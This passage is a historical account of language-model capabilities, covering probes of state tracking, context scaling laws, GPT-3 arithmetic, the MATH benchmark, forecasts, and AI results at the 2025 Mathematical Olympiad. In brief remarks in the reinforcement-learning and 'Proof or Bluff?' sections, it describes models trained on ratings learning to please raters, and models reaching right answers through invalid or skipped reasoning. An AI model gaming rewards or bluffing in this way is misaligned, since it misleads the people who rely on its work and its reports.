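Tang and colleagues looked in CodeLlama-13B for a running list of the contents of all seven boxes, updated after each operation, like one a person could keep on paper. At the end of the text, probes for the location of every object were right for less than 30% of the objects mentioned, compared with about 12% by chance. Probes for whether an object was in the box named in the question were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model apparently collects the relevant facts once it reaches the question, instead of keeping a running list.

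As Othello showed, a failed probe can't prove this. But Tang and colleagues also traced how the model finds an answer, by replacing the output of individual attention heads and measuring the effect. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. If the text states that the peach is in Box 1 and ends with "Box 1 contains the", the process has four steps:

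1. At the first "1", heads in the early layers collect the peach's position in the order of objects, for example that it came second.
2. At the "1" in the question, heads in the middle layers copy this position from the first "1".
3. At the final word, "the", other heads copy the position from the "1" in the question.
4. Heads in the later layers use the position to find the object in the text, and raise the probability of "peach".

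The model passes along something like a page reference, which it uses at the end to look up the word. It handles an object added later in much the same way, though with a partly different set of attention heads.

The model handles removal differently, by attaching a signal to the removed object's name. Tang and colleagues call this signal a remove tag. It makes that name less likely in the answer, whichever box the question is about. This causes no trouble in the standard test, where no two boxes contain the same kind of object. But if Box 0 and Box 3 each contained a pill and someone removed the one in Box 0, the model should also leave out the pill in Box 3, if the tag works as described.

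CodeLlama-13B made this mistake in 56% of such cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 27%. Erasing the tag restored the missing object in about three quarters of the failures, which is good evidence that the tag caused them. Another test removed a peach from one box and then put it in another. CodeLlama-13B left out the peach 62% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B only 1% of the time, so the larger model had overcome some of these problems.

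Models also use references to track what characters believe. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote stories in which two characters each change an object, sometimes without seeing what the other does. When asked about one character's belief, the model first retrieves a reference to the object's state, then uses it to retrieve the state. If that character could see the other, the model takes a further step to retrieve what the other did.

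Transformers can learn to combine changes correctly when a task requires it. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to predict the final order of objects after a series of rearrangements. Some learned a method resembling an associative scan, which merges neighbouring pairs of rearrangements, then merges the results in pairs until one remains, so eight rearrangements take three rounds. Tang and colleagues suspect that their models had less need for such a method because the text named each object whenever something happened to it.

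### How far back a model can look

How much earlier text a model can use depends on how much text it was trained on. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derived this relationship from two measurable properties of text.

The first is how quickly the connection between tokens weakens with distance. The strongest correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^(−β), where β depends on the collection of texts. A model has to learn these correlations from a limited sample. If the sample has P tokens, chance fluctuations in it have a size of about P^(−1/2), and the model can't detect a correlation weaker than that. The greatest usable distance, n*, is where the two are equal:

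n*^(−β) ≈ P^(−1/2), so n* ≈ P^(1/(2β))

The usable context therefore grows as a power of the amount of training text. If β were 1, a model would need four times as much training text to use twice as much context.

The second property is how much the extra context helps. As n grows, the entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens falls towards a limit, H∞, and the remaining gap shrinks roughly as n^(−γ). Putting n* in place of n gives the loss L of a model trained on P tokens:

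L − H∞ ≈ P^(−γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ at 0.325 for a collection of simple stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. To halve the remaining gap, a model would therefore need to use about eight times as much context for the stories and about 14 times as much for Wikipedia. The formula closely matched the losses of small transformers that the researchers trained on each collection. It applies when performance is limited by data rather than model size, and it assumes that a model soon learns to use the context within its reach well.

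The new theory adds a rate to the entropy argument, showing that each improvement requires much more context than the last. It may also help explain why the larger LSTMs of 2018 didn't use text from further back, since they had trained on only about two million tokens. But n* is based on average correlations, so a model that can use text from 1,000 tokens back may still fail to keep track of a particular fact, such as the keys being in the car, after 900 tokens.

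### Longer texts and newer models

Most tracking tests used texts of less than a page, and there are signs that longer texts are harder. In CodeLlama-13B, the signal that recorded which box an object had left grew weaker as the number of operations increased. The cruder signal on the object's name weakened less, but it doesn't distinguish between objects with the same name, such as two pills.

Drożdż and Heilbron don't claim that their results show human-level understanding of whole stories. They cite *Finding flawed fictions*, a 2025 study by Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, in which much larger models were worse than people at detecting plot holes. One possible reason is that no question directs the model to the inconsistency. A model that collects facts about Box 1 when asked about it may have nothing that prompts it to check whether a character who appears in one scene died three chapters earlier.

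The models in the box and story experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and they usually had to answer immediately. A model that writes out intermediate steps can list the contents of the boxes after each change, and Tang and colleagues note that this improves tracking because each step covers only a short stretch of text. The leading models of 2026 can do this, so they would probably do much better with seven boxes. A better score on that test wouldn't show how reliable they are over a long conversation or a novel, where it is hard to know in advance which facts will matter.

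The entropy argument was right that prediction pushes models towards tracking context. In the Pythia family, this ability grew with model size even though nobody had trained the models specifically to follow objects, and interventions on other models showed that they used such information when they had it. But training rewards any method that lowers loss, even if it works only most of the time. A remove tag lowers loss almost as well as an accurate record does, as long as stories rarely contain two identical pills. Models could therefore write fluently long before they tracked context reliably, a possibility that the people who expected language to come late had not allowed for.

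## 2020–2024: mathematics lags behind language, then catches up

Small errors matter more in arithmetic, where one wrong digit makes the answer wrong, than in a story, where most readers may not notice a factual slip. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 and seven smaller versions on writing news articles and doing arithmetic, so their results show how differently the two abilities improved with size. In the table, the models had seen 50 solved examples before each sum. Readers who guessed at random whether a person or a model wrote each article would have been right about half the time.

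| Parameters | Two-digit additions correct | Readers' accuracy in telling the model's articles from human ones |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 76% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 62% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 60% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 55% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 52% |

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (2020) tested GPT-3 models of different sizes. When readers tried to tell news articles written by the 6.7-billion-parameter model from human-written ones, they did only ten percentage points better than guessing, yet the same model got just one in eight two-digit additions right. Nearly all the improvement in arithmetic came with the last two increases in size, to 13 billion and then 175 billion parameters.

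The largest model's accuracy also fell quickly as the numbers got longer. It added three-digit numbers correctly 80.2% of the time, four-digit numbers about 25% of the time and five-digit numbers less than 10% of the time. It correctly answered 29.2% of two-digit multiplication problems and 21.3% of problems like 9 × (7 + 5). By contrast, when Brown and colleagues lengthened the news articles from about 200 words to about 500, readers' accuracy stayed at 52%.

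GPT-3 was doing more than repeating sums from its training text. Its developers searched that text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. Many of the model's wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

GPT-3 struggled with arithmetic partly because of how it received numbers. Tokens can split a long number into pieces of unpredictable length, so the digits of two numbers may not line up. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, gives this as one reason for GPT-3's failures, and adds that models calculate better with numbers that appear often in their training text. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) describes a version of GPT-2 trained to split numbers into digits before calculating. It was accurate on the four- and five-digit sums that GPT-3 had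 failed, though multiplication remained difficult. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), Meta's Llama 3 8B got every simple addition and subtraction right with less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters and no special training in arithmetic. Meta had trained it on about fifty times as much text as GPT-3. So a lack of parameters was not the main reason GPT-3 failed at sums.

### Twenty steps in a row

The wider problem was that mathematics usually takes many steps, and all of them have to be right. If a solution has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets the whole solution right 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 99% per step, it gets the whole solution right 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), so a nine-point gain in accuracy per step turns a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

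GPT-3's arithmetic may have seemed to arrive suddenly because tests counted only completely correct answers. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) found that models' loss on the correct answers to sums fell smoothly as the models grew. The underlying skill was improving all along, but test scores hardly rose until it was nearly reliable.

The calculation assumes that steps are independent and equally difficult, and that errors are never corrected. Real models break these assumptions. An early mistake can lead a model to make more, although by then the solution has already failed. If the model corrects half of its errors, its accuracy per step rises from 90% to 95% and its success rate rises from 12% to 36%. Uneven difficulty matters even more. If a model gets every step right on half of the problems and 80% of the steps right on the other half, it still averages 90%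 per step but solves 51% of the problems. The formula therefore shows why small gains in reliability can raise the success rate so much, but it can't be used to predict a score from a measured error rate.

A commenter called janus made the same argument under nost's essay on why larger models might disappoint, using a task of 100 tokens. At 90% reliability per token, a model would almost never succeed, at 99% it would succeed about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. nost hadn't considered this, and asked why ordinary writing, which is also produced one token after another, had improved so smoothly. nost suggested that a slightly odd word doesn't ruin a paragraph, and that most words are easy to get right even for small models. A slightly odd step is much more likely to ruin a mathematical argument.

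### A test that scale would not pass

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a collection of 12,500 competition problems for American high-school students. One of the easier problems asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones. The answer is seven: one pair of yellows and six pairs of different colours. Each problem comes with a worked solution and has a single final answer, such as a number or a formula, so a program can mark it.

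The researchers also gave 20 of the problems to each of six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 right and missed the other two because of small arithmetic errors.

On MATH, the language models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. The best was a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 trained first on a large collection of exercises and then on MATH's own training problems. GPT-3, given only a few solved examples, scored 5.2%. Having the best model write out its working before answering lowered its score to 5.3%, and Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that early mistakes were causing errors in the later steps. Another GPT-2 got only about 40% right even when given the entire worked solution except the final answer.

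Larger models scored only slightly higher. The smallest GPT-2, with 0.1 billion parameters, scored 5.4%, and a model 15 times as large scored 6.9%, a gain of about 1.3 points for every tenfold increase in size. At that rate, reaching 40% would take 26 more tenfold increases, which is how Hendrycks and colleagues arrived at a figure of around 10³⁵ parameters, more than 10²³ times as many as GPT-3 has. They concluded that scaling was solving most other text-based tasks but not this one, and that progress would need new algorithms.

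The extrapolation held up surprisingly well as a description of how scores rise with model size. In 2022 Google's PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters, scored 8.8%, while the trend predicts about 10%. The comparison is rough, since PaLM hadn't had the same special training. But the extrapolation was useless for forecasting what machines would soon do, because it assumed a fixed training method and researchers were free to change theirs. The paper that made the extrapolation already contained a hint of this, since training on the collection of exercises had raised its smallest model to the level of one 130 times the size.

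### The forecast for June 2022

In the summer of 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, one of the creators of MATH, paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Experienced forecasters predicted the best score on MATH in each of the next four Junes. Their median for June 2022 was 12.7%. According to the journalist Kelsey Piper and a co-author, the forecasters considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. They did not expect a score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt found that forecast surprisingly optimistic.

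On 30 June 2022, the day the first forecast fell due, Google announced Minerva, which scored 50.3% on the MATH benchmark. In *Minerva*, Wu (2022), who helped build the model, told users of a Lean forum that forecasters had predicted this level for 2025. He also reported that it scored 65% on Poland's national mathematics exam, above the country's average, and 82% on the British exam for 16-year-olds. Three years earlier, the network that Saxton and his co-authors trained had earned an E on questions from British exams for that age.

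Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters were wrong because the prizes were small, about $20 per person per question, or because the website limited how wide a range they could enter. Neither problem applied to another group of forecasters, whom he had paid about $2,500 for a prediction about 2026. They had given only about a one-in-four chance that the best score would be above 50% even by that year. He therefore concluded, in an online post and in the talk *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022), that progress really had been much faster than expected. He thought most machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the forecasters, as he had.

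The same forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, but by much less. They predicted 57% and the result was 68%. So the big surprise was in mathematics rather than AI generally. The forecasters seem to have treated 6.9% as a measure of what AI could do, when it was the result of a few attempts with two families of models on a new test. Early results on LAMBADA, the test of guessing a passage's last word, had looked just as poor in 2016.

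Steinhardt's forecast for the following year was much more accurate. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023), he reports that the best eligible score in June 2023 was 69.6%, close to the middle of the range he had published in advance. He had considered which methods might raise scores and by how much, rather than only extending a curve.

### Four ways to close the gap

Minerva combined several methods that researchers had developed separately. Some of the gains below are on MATH and others are on GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K in October 2021.

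| Method | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More training on mathematical text | PaLM, which became Minerva | MATH | 8.8% | 33.6% |
| Writing out intermediate steps | PaLM | GSM8K | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Voting among many answers | Minerva | MATH | 33.6% | 50.3% |
| Choosing an answer with a trained verifier | GPT-3 | GSM8K | 33% | 55% |

Google made Minerva by continuing PaLM's training on about 26 billion tokens of scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, preserving the formulas. This training accounts for the largest part of Minerva's lead over PaLM on MATH. The effect of size also depended heavily on how much mathematical text a model was trained on. Among the Minerva models, going from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters raised the score from 14.1% to 33.6%, about eight times the rate of improvement in Hendrycks and colleagues' extrapolation.

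In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed large models a few worked solutions, and the models then wrote out their own working before answering. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model that must answer at once has to do the whole calculation within that amount. If it first writes "23 apples minus 20 is 3", it can use the 3 in the next step. Wei and colleagues found that writing out the steps helped only very large models, while smaller ones produced fluent but illogical working. That explains why the same practice had lowered the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 the year before. Hendrycks and colleagues had expected written steps to become useful once a model's own working no longer led it into errors.

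A model that picks its words partly at random will give different solutions to the same problem. Minerva used voting, which means it wrote dozens of solutions to each problem and gave the most common final answer. Suppose it is right a third of the time and writes 64 solutions. The right answer gets about 21 votes, and no single wrong answer is likely to get as many because there are many ways to be wrong. Voting fails when the model makes one particular mistake more often than it gets the right answer. It also needs answers that a program can match with one another, so it can't be used to choose among essays.

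Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model, called a verifier, to judge solutions. They had the first model solve the training problems many times, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained the verifier to predict the label. On a new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked the one it rated highest. Unlike a vote, a verifier can choose a correct answer that only a few of the solutions reached. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one. A later OpenAI verifier, trained on people's judgments of each step, beat voting on MATH by about 10%, according to *AI Forecasting Two Years In*. That result was ineligible for Steinhardt's contest because of the data used in training.

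The contest also excluded calculators and programs. A version of GPT-4 that could run its own code scored 84.3% on MATH in the summer of 2023, but a program can solve some of the problems by trying a thousand possible answers, which MATH wasn't meant to test.

These scores do not show that the models could read a problem as well as they could calculate. *Language Model Behavior* cites experiments in which GPT-3 did worse on word problems after researchers added an irrelevant sentence. In other experiments it cites, slight changes in wording affected models' answers whether or not the changes altered the correct solution.

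### Rewards for right answers

Written steps, voting and verifiers all improve the answers of an existing model. OpenAI instead trained o1, announced in September 2024, by reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of reasoning before answering. On the 2024 AIME, an American contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each and 83% with a vote among 64 attempts. On MATH, o1 scored 94.8%.

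OpenAI did not publish the details of o1's training, and the model may have differed from GPT-4o in other ways. The Chinese company DeepSeek published clearer evidence of the training's effect in January 2025. It had trained a model called R1-Zero from its own base model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers, and the score on the same AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

In a simple version of the method, the model attempts a problem 16 times, and a program gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If four attempts succeed, the average reward r̄ is 0.25. Each success is then 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below it. Training moves the model's parameters in the direction

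Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log p(attempt i)

where ∇ log p(attempt i) is the change in the parameters that would most increase the probability of that attempt. The formula makes everything the model wrote in the successful attempts more likely and everything in the failures less likely. Over many thousands of problems, habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a result or abandoning a hopeless approach, become more common, although nobody has labelled them as good.

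If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every r equals r̄ and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts would have less than a 0.2% chance of a success in 16 attempts. Reinforcement learning on hard problems was therefore impractical for GPT-3, but became practical once mathematical text and written steps had produced models that sometimes solved them.

A developer with a million mathematics problems and their answers can check billions of attempts automatically. For essays, developers can pay people to rate each attempt or train another model to imitate the raters, but human ratings are slow and inconsistent, and a model trained heavily on ratings may learn to please the raters instead of writing well. Consistent with this, people in OpenAI's comparison preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics and programming, but not for some tasks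 that were mostly about language.

A model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. In one of Hendrycks and colleagues' examples, GPT-2 was asked for the smallest value of (a² + b²)/(a − b), where a and b are positive numbers with a > b and ab = 8. It gave the correct answer, 8, after a series of inequalities that make no sense. Rewarding only the final answer would have encouraged this kind of reasoning. Such flaws matter more when a problem asks for a proof, as olympiad problems do, than when it asks for a number.

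### One point short of gold

Google DeepMind used Lean to check whether proofs were correct. In July 2024 the company announced that two of its systems had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. One of the two mathematicians who marked the solutions was Gowers, who had predicted in 2000 that computers would be proving theorems before the end of the 21st century.

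AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest of the six, which only five human contestants had solved. There were far too few problems in Lean to train it on, so DeepMind used a version of its language model Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical writing into Lean statements. A mistranslation did less harm in training than it would in a claim about a famous conjecture, because AlphaProof could still practise proving or disproving the mistranslated statement.

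For each statement, AlphaProof searched for a proof step by step. A neural network that had begun as a language model suggested the next step and estimated how promising the resulting position was. Lean carried out the step or rejected it. The search spent more time on the promising branches, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero had done in chess and Go. DeepMind trained the network on each proof that Lean accepted, and the network could then solve harder problems.

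AlphaProof kept learning during the olympiad. It generated variations of the contest problem, proved the easier ones and trained on those proofs until it could solve the original.

AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language. It combined a language model with a program that derives every consequence it can from the facts about a diagram. Deduction alone often fails because the proof needs a point or line that isn't in the diagram. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for example, it helps to draw a line from the top corner to the middle of the base, which makes two triangles with matching sides. The language model proposes such additions, and the program deduces what follows from them.

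The systems earned their marks and solved the hardest problem, but the comparison with the human contestants has limits. People translated the problems into formal mathematical language by hand. AlphaProof solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for others, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. It therefore would not have met the time limit of the IMO Grand Challenge, and its code wasn't public either. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangement, which tend to be awkward to express in formal language.

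### Did mathematics need language first?

The old argument that AI would master mathematics first was that mathematics has explicit rules, results that a machine can check, and little need for knowledge of the world. AlphaProof seems to confirm the point about checking. Like the Logic Theorist, it searched for a chain of permitted steps, and its proofs could be trusted because a simple program could check them. Unlike the Logic Theorist, it had a good way of choosing the next step, which it learned from its own checked proofs.

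AlphaGeometry provides the best evidence that mathematics could have caught up without machines learning human language. The first version, published in January 2024, used a language model trained to predict the next token in about 100 million computer-generated geometry examples, with no English text. On 30 olympiad problems, the deductive program alone solved 14. Adding human-written rules of thumb for choosing extra points to add to a diagram raised this to 18, and replacing those rules with the trained model raised it to 25. DeepMind also trained AlphaGeometry 2's model from scratch on computer-generated examples.

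Geometry is unusual because a program can generate endless valid problems about triangles and circles. In most of mathematics, interesting problems are harder to generate, so AlphaProof took its problems from what people had written and needed a language model to translate them into formal statements. AlphaZero could learn Go by playing against itself because its opponent improved as it did, but proving a theorem doesn't produce a slightly harder one to try next.

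The dependence is clearer for o1, which reasoned in ordinary language and had to be able to solve some problems before it could learn anything from rewards. In 2021 nost had guessed that reasoning would need something like this combination. In nost's own thinking, a "babbler" produced plausible arguments and a critic rejected most of them, whereas GPT-3 could only babble and could not retract anything. nost doubted that a transformer would develop the critic by itself and thought that a language model might work better as part of a larger program. AlphaProof was such a program, with Lean as the critic. o1 criticized its arguments largely in the text it wrote, which nost had not expected, but it needed reinforcement learning to do this well.

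People who had expected mathematics to come first were therefore right that machines would become good at it because solutions are easy to check, but this did not put it ahead of language. A system benefits from easy checking only if it produces correct solutions often enough to learn from them. Outside special areas such as geometry, the first systems to do this on olympiad-level problems had initially been trained to predict text.

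## 2025: olympiad gold and the forecasts it overtook

In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems came within a point of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). A year later two AI systems scored gold, sooner than most people who recorded forecasts in 2021 and 2022 had expected.

Two of the best-documented forecasts came out of an argument between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano thought AI progress mostly follows smooth trends, while Yudkowsky thought the trends could break at any time. In November 2021 they looked for an event whose probability they clearly disagreed on.

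Christiano first gave AI about a 1% chance of winning a gold medal by 2024. He extrapolated the scores of theorem-proving programs roughly linearly, and guessed that in five years they would solve a tenth of olympiad-standard problems, excluding geometry and one easy type of inequality. Yudkowsky suspected that theorem proving was missing one good idea, as Go programs had been before they combined neural networks with tree search. He gave AI at least a 16% chance of winning gold by the end of 2025.

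Christiano moved his estimate to just under 4% for 2025, then read through the olympiads from 2011 to 2020 to see which problems a very strong theorem prover could solve. He found that solving four of the six problems had sometimes been enough for gold. He thought a machine would probably have failed in four of the ten years but could conceivably have won gold in the other six, so he raised his estimate to 8%.

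The final terms, which Christiano published in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, covered the olympiads of 2022 to 2025. An AI built before the contest had to score gold within the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, the Lean contest announced in 2019. Christiano and Yudkowsky staked credibility instead of money. If an AI succeeded, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit, so someone who had trusted the two equally would now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit.

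Later in 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and others were superforecasters, who had outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts gave the July 2025 gold-medal result an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. The experts' median date for a gold medal was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035.

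A narrower question, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), opened on the forecasting website Metaculus in March 2021. Its rules, quoted in *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, require the AI to earn the equivalent of gold on the "most current IMO test", so old papers don't count. The developers also have to make the AI public before the contest starts.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Error, measured from July 2025 |
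|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, November 2021 | Gold by an open-source AI | Median 2039 | About 14 years late, ignoring the open-source condition |
| Christiano, February 2022 | Gold in 2022–2025 by an AI built before the contest | Under 8% | Gave no median year |
| Yudkowsky, February 2022 | The same | Over 16% | Gave no median year |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Gold by an AI | Median 2030 | About 5 years late |
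| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | The same | Median 2035 | About 10 years late |
| Metaculus, October 2024 | Gold by an open-source AI | Median July 2026 | About 1 year late, ignoring the open-source condition |

By Christiano and Yudkowsky's scoring rule, the tournament's experts beat its superforecasters by almost two bits on the olympiad gold question. But over the 38 questions with known outcomes, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both groups expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world had by 2024, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

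Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's olympiad project in 2025, had been more pessimistic still. In 2021 his doctoral supervisor, Jacob Steinhardt, had him forecast AI's progress in mathematics by July 2025. Wei predicted a score of 30% on the MATH benchmark and thought everyone else was too optimistic. Minerva passed 30% within a year.

Some people expected a collection of narrow programs to win gold. A commenter on Christiano's post, who had been on the jury of another difficult contest, pointed out that software can solve most olympiad geometry problems by turning them into polynomial equations. The commenter thought a system of such specialised solvers might have scored 35 out of 42 on the 2015 paper, with little ability to handle the sixth problem. Gold won this way would have been weak evidence of general mathematical ability.

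### Thirty-five points out of 42

Forecasters were still divided just before the 2025 olympiad, which took place on 15 and 16 July in Australia. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money market on the bet, stood at 45% on 12 July, down from an earlier high of 85%. After OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, the price jumped to 93%. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later.

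Both companies' systems solved the first five problems and missed the sixth. That gave them 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), 26 of the 630 human contestants scored higher.

Google's score has better independent support than OpenAI's. IMO coordinators graded Google's solutions, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes him saying the graders found most of the solutions easy to follow. OpenAI recruited its own graders, three former olympiad medallists who had to agree on every mark. It published the proofs so others could check them, but the account of how the model produced them comes from the company itself.

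The systems read the problems and wrote their proofs in English. DeepMind's 2024 systems had needed people to translate the problems and had taken up to three days on a single one. In 2025 OpenAI gave its model two sessions of four and a half hours, the same as the contestants, and said the model had no internet access or other tools. Google's system explored several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google had given it good solutions to earlier problems and some general advice on olympiad questions.

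About two months before the contest, the IMO had invited OpenAI to enter a Lean version of it. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language. Two language models reached gold by writing proofs in prose, whereas most of the forecasts dated from a time when a formal theorem prover seemed the most likely winner. Formal systems did almost as well, with Harmonic's Aristotle also solving five problems and ByteDance's Seed-Prover solving four.

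Google's and OpenAI's systems both failed to solve the problem of finding the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. The minimum is 2,112 tiles, compared with 4,048 for the natural idea of leaving a diagonal uncovered. The problem is in combinatorics, as were the problems DeepMind's systems failed to solve the year before.

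OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth problem. Wei considered this encouraging, because language models often give a confident wrong answer when they can't solve a problem. He also told Scientific American that some of the model's proofs ran to five or ten pages and stayed consistent, while many leading models still couldn't write a fully coherent five-page report. If he was right, models could write long, coherent proofs before they could write equally coherent ordinary prose. But Wei was describing his own team's work, and even if the proofs were coherent, they were not necessarily well written. Ernest Davis, who had tested GPT-3 with Gary Marcus, compared them to a talk by an unpractised speaker who keeps muttering reassurances.

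Terence Tao warned against simple comparisons of AI systems with each other or with the human contestants. He pointed out that students would do much better if their team leader gave them several days, rewrote the questions, let all six work together, or submitted only the best of their six solutions. A leader could also quietly withdraw a team that had failed. Tao said he wouldn't comment on any self-reported result unless the company had disclosed its method before the contest.

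Such choices can have a large effect. The publicly available language models that the project MathArena tested on the 2025 paper scored at most 16 points (38.1%), short of a bronze medal. But two outside researchers, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, reported that one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could solve five of the six problems, enough for gold, if a program repeatedly made it check and revise its work.

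Google's result appears to meet the terms of the bet, which would give Yudkowsky his one bit. Christiano had written that neither of them had thought very carefully about the question, and that readers could reasonably leave their views mostly unchanged whoever won.

Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the four olympiads, and this didn't happen under his rules. In 2024 AlphaProof solved problem 6, which is usually the hardest. But to exclude problems that are easier for machines, Christiano had specified that problem 3 would count as the hardest if it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as they were in 2024. AlphaProof failed on problem 3. In 2025 the hardest problem was the one about tiles.

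Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* shows a real-money market with about $1 million in trades, in which "Yes" fell to a tenth of a cent. Traders were betting on "No" despite the gold scores because the rules relied on an announcement by the IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize, both competitions for AI developers. The Metaculus question about open-source AI was also still open that November, with a median forecast of August 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *DeepSeek Pushes Open-Source Math AI to Olympiad Heights* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a downloadable model that it claimed solved five of the 2025 problems. But DeepSeek released it months after the contest.

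### Right answers without proofs

Four months before the olympiad, language models seemed hardly able to write proofs, though they already scored very high on contests that ask only for a final answer. OpenAI reported that o3-mini, a small reasoning model, solved 87% of the problems on the 2024 AIME.

Training that rewards only correct final answers doesn't discourage skipping the reasoning, because an answer can be right without it. Someone asked for the sum of the first 100 odd numbers, for example, might notice that the first few sums are 1, 4, 9 and 16, and write 10,000. The answer is correct, but the person hasn't shown that the pattern continues.

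In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave several reasoning models the six problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad in March 2025, within hours of their release. People with olympiad experience marked the full proofs by the contest's usual standards. Every model in the first round, including o3-mini, averaged below 5%, or about two points out of 42. None of the nearly 150 solutions earned full marks. Models generalised from small cases without proof and treated the steps that most needed an argument as obvious. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released that month and the researchers added later, scored about a quarter of the marks.

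The two gold-scoring systems got 83% of the marks in July. Most of that rise came from better systems rather than from giving the old ones more time. But the rise exaggerates how fast publicly available models improved, because both companies used experimental versions, and OpenAI's could work on a problem for hours. Wei said his team had gone beyond rewards based on a clear-cut check, because nobody can verify a multi-page proof by comparing it with a number. OpenAI didn't explain how it graded proofs during training.

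The models of early 2025 were also better at proofs than results from the American olympiad had suggested. Bieganowski, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Putnam-like dataset summary*, describe 96 problems that they wrote with Google DeepMind in the style of the Putnam undergraduate contest. The problems were new, so the models couldn't have seen them in training. The four mathematicians gave each of 576 solutions from six models a mark out of ten, checking the whole argument. They also marked the same models' solutions to the real 2024 Putnam, though without the official marking scheme. The table shows the average marks.

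| Model | New problems | 2024 Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.7 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| o4-mini | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| o3-mini | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Petrov and colleagues had also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and R1, and all three had scored below 5%. On the new problems they earned roughly half the marks. One reason is that the marking scheme gave generous partial credit. Another is that university contests mostly test how skilfully people use advanced material, which language models have learned well. Bieganowski and colleagues think the IMO depends more on originality. The new set also left out geometry and combinatorics.

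Models differed in how often they turned a good idea into a proof. o3-mini got between two and eight marks for 41% of its solutions, because it often found the right approach but couldn't complete the argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were nearly all completely right or completely wrong. R1 often gave only a sketch, but the prompts hadn't asked for a full proof, so its marks may understate what it could do. In analysis, the part of mathematics that includes calculus, some models reached the correct answer through numerical approximations that no contest would accept, a fault that a test of final answers would have missed.

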